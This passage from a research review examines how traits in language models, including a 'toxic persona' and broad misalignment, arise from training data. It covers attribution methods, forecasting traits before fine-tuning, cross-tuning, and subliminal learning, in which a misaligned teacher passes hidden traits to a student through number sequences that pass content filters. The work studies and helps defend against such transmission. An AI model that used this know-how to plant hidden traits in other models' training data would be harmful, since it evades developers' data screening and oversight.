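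Some of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model whose earlier training included good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model whose earlier training included extra bad examples also chose it less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a model that is better at representing a bad character can still be less likely to act like one.

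Adding the good examples only in mid-training, the last tenth of training before fine-tuning, still produced most of the benefit. Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that the earliest part of pretraining is the natural time to intervene, because trait directions form then. But the mid-training result suggests that a model's tendency to *use* a persona can still be changed long after the model has learned to represent it.

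Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, and their main results do not show whether any persona feature changed. They also varied text about AI, while many of the pages Vetter and colleagues found are about human or fictional villains. Removing those pages and then looking for the toxic persona feature would be a more direct test of where it came from.

### Changing the data behind an internal component

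A version of that test exists for simpler parts of a model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced the origin of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much each training sample had contributed to a head with an influence function. This is a formula that approximates what would happen if the sample counted for slightly more in training:

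$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_u} L(z)^{\top}\, H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} f$$

$\theta_u$ is the parameters of the head, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on sample $z$, and $f$ measures how well the head performs its function. The gradient of $L$ describes how training on the sample would change the parameters, and the gradient of $f$ describes which changes would affect $f$. A sample has a large influence when the two gradients align. The matrix $H_u$ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions.

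The researchers then reran part of the training of small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. When they skipped the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total, the heads formed later. When they repeated those samples, the heads formed sooner. Skipping or repeating random samples made little difference. Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as computer markup, which makes sense because the heads continue patterns.

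But the heads in all these models eventually became about equally strong. In another experiment, the heads still developed to some extent when the model ignored a random 95% of the samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential samples mainly affect how quickly a head forms, and that whether it eventually forms depends on the training data as a whole.

Persona features might behave in the same way. Malicious characters appear in novels, news reports, court records and arguments on social media, so a model that never saw a fan page about villains would probably learn about villainy from those sources instead. No single set of documents would then be the source of the feature. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues report only preliminary, qualitative examples for SAE features, and OLMo-3-7B is more than 40 times as large as their largest retrained model.

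### Whether attribution methods find the right documents

Retraining a large model without each suspected set of documents would cost far too much, so researchers usually estimate each set's effect with methods like the influence function. They also look for training documents that produce similar activations, have similar meanings or share words with the text they want to explain. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods of these four kinds on 35 fine-tuned models.

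Methods of different kinds mostly ranked documents differently. The rankings from gradient methods, which include influence functions, had almost no correlation with those based on similarity of meaning. The researchers also tested whether the scores from one method could predict which of two documents another would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. When the two methods were of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only between those based on shared words and those based on similar meanings. Vetter and colleagues ranked pages by activation, while Chen and colleagues used gradients, so their methods could easily identify different documents for the same persona feature.

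To find out which method is wrong when methods disagree, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They therefore knew exactly which documents had taught the model each fact, and could measure what share of those documents each method found.

Most gradient methods did badly, and the two best, TRAK and EK-FAC, got worse when more documents taught the same fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of sources found fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. A method that compares the model's final activations was weak throughout. A simple word search did well, but only because the invented facts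 contained distinctive words.

These results are discouraging for persona features, which a model probably learns from far more than 50 documents, with no distinctive word in common.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, its gradient is

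$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the second loss compares the odds for and against the token. When the model has learned a token so well that $p$ is 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks its gradient to a hundredth. The tokens that the model learned best therefore leave the weakest trace. Using the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

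Vetter and colleagues also averaged the feature's activation over each page, rather than taking the single highest activation, because they wanted pages that were relevant throughout. But a long news report with one vicious quotation would then rank low, even if quotations like that had helped the model learn the feature.

Checking an attribution method against real retraining has its own difficulty, because training involves chance. Two models trained on the same data can differ if they start from different random numbers or see the data in a different order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how this affects the usual test. In that test, researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and correlate its outputs with what the attribution method predicted. If they train $n$ models on each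 subset and average the outputs, the expected correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/n}}$$

$\lambda$ is the variance due to chance in training divided by the variance due to the choice of data. Vary and colleagues estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2. With one training run per subset, even a method that predicted the effect of the data perfectly would score only about 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2.

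The same numbers give something like a repeatability, the share of variation due to the data. It equals $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 0.23 for the classifier and 0.72 for GPT-2. Training a second model on the same data is like testing the same warbler twice, because both show how much of a score would recur. Vary and colleagues found that two training runs per subset are enough to estimate the effect of chance and correct for it.

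The error bars in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment on stories about AI come from eight ways of formatting the questions, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained each model again. The fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be luck, especially as there was a similar drop on the textbook questions. The rise from 45% to 51% after adding bad examples is much less certain.

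## Forecasting a trait from data before training

Tracing a trait to its data starts with a model that already has the trait. Developers would rather know before training, while they can still leave the data out. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the toxic persona feature rose at 5% bad data, but they measured it after training, which is too late for this purpose.

A trait direction might, because a developer can compute it before any fine-tuning and then check where the new data lies along it.

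### The projection screen

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a screen that measures how far a training example's activations diverge from the original model's along a trait direction. The developer runs each prompt through the model together with the dataset's answer, and averages the activations over that answer. The model then writes its own answer to the same prompt, and the developer averages those activations too. The score for the dataset is the average difference along the direction:

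$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_i, y_i) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_i, y'_i)\right]\cdot \hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the dataset's answer, $y'_i$ is the model's own answer, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the trait direction, scaled to length 1. A high score predicts that training will shift the model towards the trait.

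Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have only two dimensions and the "evil" direction is (0.6, 0.8). A user asks about squealing brakes. The dataset's answer, which is to ignore them, has an average activation of (3, 4), and the model's own answer has (2, 1). The difference is (1, 3), and its projection on the direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. Averages over two whole datasets, also invented, might look like this:

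| Dataset | Training answers | Model's own answers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad car advice | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Sober answers about war crimes | 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

Without the subtraction, the war crimes data would look more dangerous than the car advice. It scores high because of its subject, and the model's own answers on that subject score just as high. The model would already write much the same thing, so training on this data will change it little. The car advice differs sharply from what the model would have written, so training will push the model toward it.

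*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses a different baseline, comparing each training example with averages over safe and unsafe reference texts. This avoids generating an answer to every prompt, but a harmless example on a grim subject might lie close to the unsafe average.

Subtracting the model's own answer removes the effect of topic but not of style. Human answers may be shorter and blunter than a chatbot's, so if the "evil" direction partly captures bluntness, a dataset of decent human answers will get a high score.

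### One direction as forecaster and judge

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the original persona-vector study (Chen, Arditi and others, 2025) found strong correlations between projections of this kind and later changes in behaviour. Several newer studies test methods similar to this screen.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features instead of a single direction. They studied Dolci, a public dataset of preference pairs. Each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so the rejected answer is a ready-made baseline. They grouped features that tend to be active together and calculated how much more often each group was active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Chosen answers may activate more features just because they are longer, so they also subtracted the average difference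 in the rest of the dataset.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed ($R^2$ = 0.9). Forecasts of changes on particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the same features were used to make the forecast and to measure the result. Training makes a model's answers more like the preferred ones, so if the preferred answers are high on some feature, the trained model's answers will probably be higher on it too, whatever the feature represents. Suppose a direction labelled "evil" really tracks exclamation marks. Data full of exclamation marks will score high, the trained model will use more of them, and its activations will move along the direction as forecast. The forecast and the result could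 then correlate nearly perfectly without any change in the model's malice.

The remedy is to score the behaviour with a measure that uses neither the direction nor the features. Bhalla and colleagues did some of this. Their analysis indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on a safety evaluation. Sycophancy about physics also became more common, as forecast. But they picked these out as some of the most striking results, so these examples don't show how often such forecasts fail.

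A controlled test in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers rewrote a small part of the training data to teach a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. They had computed a direction for each trait from separate examples, using a model that had not seen the altered data. When they used such directions to counteract the trait during training, for example by lowering the reward for answers that expressed it, GPT-4.1 judged the trait much less common afterwards. Deleting individual words or word fragments from the training data worked less reliably for broad traits.

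*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal advice, shows how much a result can be exaggerated when the same judge model both selects replies and scores them. One judge picked the best of 64 replies to each of 256 situations, based on how closely the reply matched a human adviser's manner. When a judge from another developer scored the same picks, the improvement was only 28% as large as it had been by the first judge's scores. For the general quality of the advice, it was 56% as large.

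### Forecasts checked against behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. They computed a direction from pairs of harmful and harmless answers and ranked all 378,341 preference pairs in the training data by their similarity to it. To test whether the top-ranked pairs contributed to this behaviour, they removed them and repeated the preference training. They used a judge model to score the behaviour.

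The table compares this with three other ways of choosing what to remove. Before any removal, 7.63% of answers were harmful.

| Pairs removed | Direction | Gradient method | Toxicity judge | Random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 6.78% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 8.18% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 6.67% |

The direction clearly finds data that matters, but a judge that only rates how toxic the answers are does about as well. The values in the random column span 1.5 percentage points, probably partly because of chance in training, so the gap between 2.86% and 3.61% could easily be luck.

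Strictly speaking, this is tracing rather than forecasting, because the harmful answers that define the direction came from the trained model. But Xiao and Aranguri took all the activations from the model before preference training, so someone who already had examples of the behaviour they feared could apply the same ranking in advance.

A true forecast is harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a dataset's activations, added a multiple of that average to the activations of the untrained model, and asked the model about its favourite animal, leader or place. The datasets were meant to instil a preference for something that their text never mentions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

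| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the fall seems to come from the training itself, an effect that a dataset's average activation can't reveal.

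Wang, Xu and colleagues tried multiples between 0 and 8 and reported the best result, so even the close forecasts depended on knowing the outcome. In a version that used four training examples, changing the multiple from 2 to 3 changed the forecast for Reagan from 17.6% to zero. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model would not know which forecast to believe.

### Forecasting without a direction

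One can also forecast a trait just by reading the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one of these failures by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The answers come from multiple-choice tests of the trained models.

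Leading language models did little better than chance when simply asked for a forecast, but the researchers' own system did better. In that system, a language model inspects the data, and another step rates how strongly the data pushes towards each failure. A statistical formula fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs then turns the ratings and two background rates into a probability that the failure will increase. The test used stronger models and datasets not used in the fitting. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time.

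The system's probabilities were only moderately informative. Its Brier score was 0.134. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an increase and 0 otherwise), so lower is better. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17.

How useful the forecasts look also depends on which outcome is measured. Chen, Lee and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations. On the multiple-choice tests, all four models they tried were less misaligned with filtering than without it. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped.

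This system never looks at activations, so its success isn't evidence for any trait direction. The evidence for a direction would be stronger if it forecast changes that a careful reader of the data misses. Wang, Xu and colleagues provide a hint of such evidence, since GPT-4o and a keyword search both failed to detect the hidden preferences in their datasets.

### What does the predicting

When a direction computed in advance predicts separately scored behaviour, it carries information about what the model will do, but it may be picking up something other than the trait it is named after.

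The formula in *Alignment Forecasting* relies almost entirely on the dataset's highest rating for any of the failures, so it mostly forecasts general misbehaviour. A correct forecast of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that the data teaches sycophancy in particular.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar problem with readings taken inside the model. A reading taken before fine-tuning on insecure code correlated at 0.785 to 0.800 with how far a measure of misalignment later moved across test prompts. But the reading for insecure code predicted the movement after training on the educational control data nearly as well, and the reading for the control data likewise predicted the movement after training on insecure code. Most of the correlation therefore reflects how easily fine-tuning moves the measure on each prompt, regardless of the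 intent behind the data.

Fine-tuning also seems to move activations in much the same direction whatever trait it teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on different traits and measured the shift in each copy's activations on 50 neutral prompts. A component common to all the copies made up about half the length of each shift. A trait direction that overlaps with this component could appear to predict the effects of almost any fine-tuning.

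Removing the shared component did not make the rest easy to interpret, since traits that were opposites in behaviour still did not correspond to opposite shifts in activation. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes directions computed by prompting a model, in which "outgoing" and "solitary" are nearly opposite (cosine similarity −0.84). Some of this opposition may come from prompting for opposite traits. Still, a model's activations may shift differently when it is prompted to play a character than when it is trained, and the projection screen assumes that the two shifts are similar.

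Style is another rival explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once. The effect depended largely on response length, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A direction that partly tracks length could have appeared to forecast the original result.

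To separate these explanations, researchers could forecast several traits at once. The "evil" direction should predict judged malice better than it predicts flattery. It should also predict malice better than the sycophancy direction or a simple count of words does. Cronbach and Meehl looked for the same kind of pattern in their anxiety test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways, so that rate is too coarse for this purpose.

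### When the name is wrong

Kumar and colleagues provide an example of how a forecast could predict a change correctly but give it the wrong name. They sorted advice into five styles by how comforting it is and whether it helps people face their situation and decide for themselves. "Stoic" advice is challenging and constructive, while "Doomer" advice is harsh and offers no way forward.

OLMo-3-7B mostly reassured people, so the researchers trained copies of it to imitate human replies from Reddit. The copies challenged users far more, but in situations where the human reply had been Stoic, between 57% and 68% of their replies were Doomer. Blinded human raters scored the copies about 1.5 points lower than the original for truth and accountability on a seven-point scale. A direction computed from comforting and challenging replies and labelled "honesty" might have correctly predicted a large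 shift, but the label would have been wrong.

The study also found that simple classifiers could identify the appropriate manner from the model's activations on a prompt more accurately than the model's replies expressed it. Imitating human replies could make this information easier to extract while making the advice worse. A forecast based on activations alone might therefore show improvement when users would notice a decline.

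### Forecasts from relatives and genomes

Animal breeders have a similar tool. In the simplest case, with no shared environment, the expected deviation of an offspring from the population mean is the heritability times the average deviation of its parents:

$$E[\text{offspring}] = h^2 \times \text{parental average}$$

The simpler estimate of heritability for Dominance in chimpanzees is 0.24. At that value, parents who average one standard deviation above the mean should have offspring who average about a quarter of a standard deviation above it. The correlation between the parents' average and an offspring's score would be only $h^2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.17. A pedigree can therefore help predict the average of many offspring, but is of little use for predicting the score of any one of them.

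Genomic prediction uses DNA instead of the parents' scores. Researchers estimate a small effect for each of many genetic variants from a group of animals with known scores, then add up the effects of the variants that a new animal carries. This can distinguish full siblings, which have the same parental average.

But the method predicts whatever the scores measure. If keepers mistake size for dominance, it will predict size, and accurate predictions won't reveal the mistake. The formula in *Alignment Forecasting* has the same limitation, because the researchers fitted it to multiple-choice results and it did best at predicting other multiple-choice results.

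A trait direction has an advantage here because researchers don't fit it to the results of earlier fine-tuning, so a successful forecast is less guaranteed in advance. But if the judge model that helped to define the direction also scores the trained model, its mistakes can still affect both the forecast and the measured result.

Forecasts of either kind can also fail in a new setting. The link between *DRD4* and exploration, for example, did not hold in every population of great tits. Similarly, the texts used to compute a direction might pair bad advice with a mocking tone that is absent from a dataset of calm, subtly wrong medical answers. If the direction relied on that tone, it would not flag the medical answers, even though they are more dangerous.

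## Differences between models and transmission from model to model

To predict an animal's traits, a breeder needs to know which animals are related, but it isn't obvious what being related means for language models. Two models can resemble each other because developers fine-tuned both from the same pretrained model, because both learned from the same texts, or because one learned from the other's output. To define a counterpart of heritability for models, researchers have to specify which of these count as being related.

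### What could play the part of the genome

One option is to treat the pretrained model as the genotype and fine-tuning as the environment. Every fine-tuned copy of a model starts with the same weights, which affect how it responds to later training. On this view, the copies of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained are clones, so estimating heritability would require several different pretrained models.

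Even then, the estimate would be more like a comparison of inbred strains than the figures for chimpanzees. Researchers can pick out additive effects in chimpanzees because each parent passes on half of its gene variants, whereas a fine-tuned copy starts with the whole of the model it was fine-tuned from.

A bigger difficulty is that pretraining is itself learning from text. If a model learned its toxic persona feature from stories about villains, calling the feature innate only means that the model learned it during pretraining rather than later.

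The training data is the other candidate for the counterpart of genes. Developers reuse datasets from one model to the next, drop parts of them and mix in new ones, so models can be related to different degrees, as animals are. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting numbers would be like identical twins, and any lasting differences between them would count as part of the permanent environment effect. On this view, training a copy of a model on bad car advice is more like inserting a gene than giving it a harsh upbringing.

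The same experiment can therefore show that a trait is environmental or genetic, depending on the analogy. It is safer to name the factor the researchers varied, such as the pretrained model, the fine-tuning data or the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a training run).

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Biologists can separate the effects of birth family from those of upbringing by cross-fostering, which means swapping eggs or newborn young between parents. If the young grow up to resemble their genetic parents more than their foster parents, upbringing after the swap is unlikely to explain the resemblance.

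Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did something similar with language models, called cross-tuning, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the collection of instructions and answers that went with each. OLMo's collection, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. T5's collection, Flan, consists of single questions and answers covering more than a thousand language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each collection separately, using three random seeds per combination, making 12 fine-tuned copies.

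They then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment known from research on people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model to choose an allocation level. In a second prompt, they asked the same question, but first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. Higher answers to the second prompt give a positive score, on a scale from −1 to 1.

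Copies that shared a pretrained model had more similar sets of scores than copies that shared instruction data. The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for copies grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 for copies grouped by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

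Particular biases also tended to keep their sign after the swap. On one test of belief bias, in which a conclusion's believability sways a judgment about logic, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After cross-tuning, most OLMo copies still had negative scores and most T5 copies still had positive ones.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. That is fair as a comparison between the two factors, but 0.104 is a low score. Another of their measures, the Calinski–Harabasz index ($CH$), gives a better idea of the size of the effect, because for two groups it converts into a share of the variation:

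$$\text{share between groups} = \frac{CH}{CH + n - 2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models (12, or 14 with the two originals). The pretrained model then accounts for roughly 20% of the variation in bias scores and the instruction data for roughly 13%. Grouping the models at random would account for about 9%. Most of the variation must come from something else, such as training randomness or the way a particular model responds to particular data.

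Two pretrained models, or four with the replication, are also a very small sample. Using two is like estimating heritability from two families. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training text, so "pretraining" here includes all these differences. The swap also happened late, after pretraining, whereas biologists usually foster animals soon after birth or even before hatching.

Cognitive biases also differ from persona features, because a model can be prone to anchoring without any change in the character it presents. The researchers did not measure features inside the models. The study is a good template for research on traits such as malice or sycophancy, but its result may not apply to them.

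### How the shares depend on the datasets

An invented example shows how to divide up the variation in a cross-tuning experiment. Each score measures sycophancy from 0 to 100, averaged over enough seeds that chance no longer matters.

| | Plain chat data | Friendly chat data | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 40 | 46 | 43 |
| Mean | 50 | 58 | 54 |

Each pretrained model's mean is 11 points from the overall mean of 54, so the pretrained model contributes 11² = 121 to the variance. Each dataset's mean is 4 points from 54, so the dataset contributes 4² = 16. The friendly data raises Model A's score by 10 points and Model B's by only 6, so each score also differs by 1 point from the score expected from adding the two effects. This adds 1² = 1, for a total variance of 138.

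If replies that openly flatter the user replace the friendly data, the scores in that column rise to 90 and 66. The means for the two models are then 75 and 53, still 22 points apart, but the means for the two datasets become 50 and 78.

| Source of variance | Plain and friendly data | Plain and flattering data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained model | 121 (88%) | 121 (38%) |
| Fine-tuning data | 16 (12%) | 196 (62%) |
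| Combination of the two | 1 (under 1%) | 1 (under 1%) |

The pretrained model's share falls from 88% to 38% even though the difference between the models hasn't changed. This is Lewontin's objection applied to language models. Tulu-2 and Flan are general-purpose collections, and neither was meant to teach a bias, so the study resembles the first column more than the second. If one collection had consisted of wrong car advice and the researchers had scored misalignment, the data would probably have mattered far more.

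### Individuality or a habit of rating high

A stable difference between models can reflect only how they use a rating scale. Similarly, a person who circles six on every item of a questionnaire is not necessarily more anxious, sociable and aggressive than everyone else.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tried to separate this habit from genuine differences. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral a word is. Each model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings. For every scale, they divided a rating into parts:

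$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\tau_i$ is the part of word $i$'s rating that the models share. Kriegmair and Wulff call this part "trait", but it describes the word, not a model. $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s tendency to rate everything high or low, and $\iota_{ij}$ is its idiosyncrasy, meaning how it rates that word in particular. The last term, $\epsilon_{ijk}$, is noise between repetitions.

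On average, agreement accounted for 32.1% of the variation and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Idiosyncrasy was lowest for how pleasant a word is (4.8%) and highest for how strongly a word suggests one gender (34.0%). It also followed a pattern, because a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations.

Itzhak and colleagues subtract the answer to a neutral prompt from the answer to the paired loaded prompt, so a constant tendency to answer high does not inflate their scores. Average sycophancy scores usually lack this correction. A model that is effusive about everything may therefore score high even if it is no more effusive when the user is wrong.

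The idiosyncrasy share is closer to repeatability than to heritability. It shows that the models differ consistently, but it can't show whether training text, architecture or fine-tuning is responsible, because the ten models differ in all three. The ten include two Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Checking whether the two models in each pair deviate from the consensus in similar ways would be a crude test of family resemblance.

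### Differences due to chance

Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than knowledge-test scores did. For some biases, one seed produced a score near zero and another a much higher one. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. This is only moderate agreement for models that are supposed to be the same, but the copies were also trained with a method that uses fewer computing resources and, in T5's case, on a small part of the original data.

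Chance can also make models differ during pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seeds, using small models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how much the runs disagreed about the next token. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different as they had started.

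By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns and verbs, and they disagreed more on rare words than they had at the start. A trait such as malice presumably shows more in a model's nouns and verbs than in its use of "the", so average agreement may understate how much traits vary between seeds. This is only a guess, because Fehlauer and colleagues did not measure traits, and their models were tiny by current standards.

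### Passing on a preference through numbers

Models can be alike because they share origins, and also because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that such training can transmit traits the text never mentions, which they call subliminal learning. In their main experiments, a teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls or broad misalignment, wrote only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers acquired the trait.

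An earlier post about the research, *Subliminal Learning*, reported that this happens only when teacher and student share a base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the condition a little more broadly, saying that teacher and student in those experiments had to share a base model or be matched in behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point helps, and a simplified calculation conveys the idea. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error as its loss, changes its parameters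 by

$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows how far the two point the same way:

$$\Delta^{\top} s = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves it slightly in the same direction. This holds even if all the prompts are about numbers. If the student starts from a different model, its outputs depend on its parameters in a different way, so the guarantee no longer applies.

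On either analogy, the genome is incomplete, because the numbers carry the preference but how well a student picks it up depends on which model is trained on them. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues also caution that the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, are simple.

### The trait direction as the thing inherited

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied what the student learns. They gave a teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and computed the average change in its activations, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed their trait directions. After the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations had shifted in a similar direction.

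Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers kept almost all of the preference from passing to the students. Resetting the student's activations along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the preference. The direction seems to explain most, but not all, of the transfer.

Steering also helps to explain why some preferences don't transfer. In a test of 16 animals, the better a direction worked for steering the original model towards an animal, the more likely student models were to acquire a preference for that animal. Steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer them.

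Blank and colleagues think transfer between different models fails because the traces that a direction leaves in a list of numbers are specific to one model. In their tests, steering a model with its own direction made its own numbers easier to predict, but helped less reliably with numbers from another model.

### Which kinds of kinship matter

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the traces are not entirely specific. They used small models with public training histories, so they could separately vary what teacher and student had in common. Some pairs shared their starting weights, the random numbers from which pretraining begins, while others shared the order of their training data or the text itself.

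The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and by how many percentage points the probability typically rose in those cases. The control students had learned from numbers generated by an unbiased teacher.

| Model family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---:|---:|
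| Pythia | Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, not text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The preference even passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. Starting weights seem to matter more than data order in Pythia. In OLMo, text may matter slightly more than starting weights, but the differences are too small to rely on. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

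These results come from students trained only on the teacher's numbers. In other experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. How much the similarity between teacher and student matters therefore depends on how much information the student receives.

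Transfer can also be one-sided. With that second method, the smallest Pythia model tested passed a preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. Comparisons of snapshots from pretraining showed that a model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to acquire one develop at different times. If a student doesn't resemble its teacher, either model may be the cause.

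### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues asked whether a trait survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples in which the assistant named the owl, and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. A filter kept only answers made of digits, spaces and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, then had it write new sequences to train the next copy. They repeated this through the tenth generation and ran three lineages.

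Models in each generation were asked 20 questions about choosing an animal. The three teachers mentioned an owl in every answer. The share of answers mentioning an owl fell to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model did not mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

If every step had kept only 55.6% of the previous rate, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls about 0.3% of the time. Most of the loss came at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. A similar pattern can occur when a breeder selects extreme parents once and then lets their descendants mate at random. The average drops in the first generation and then stays roughly level, because the parents were extreme partly for reasons their genes don't pass on. The owl lineages kept declining after the first step, but more slowly.

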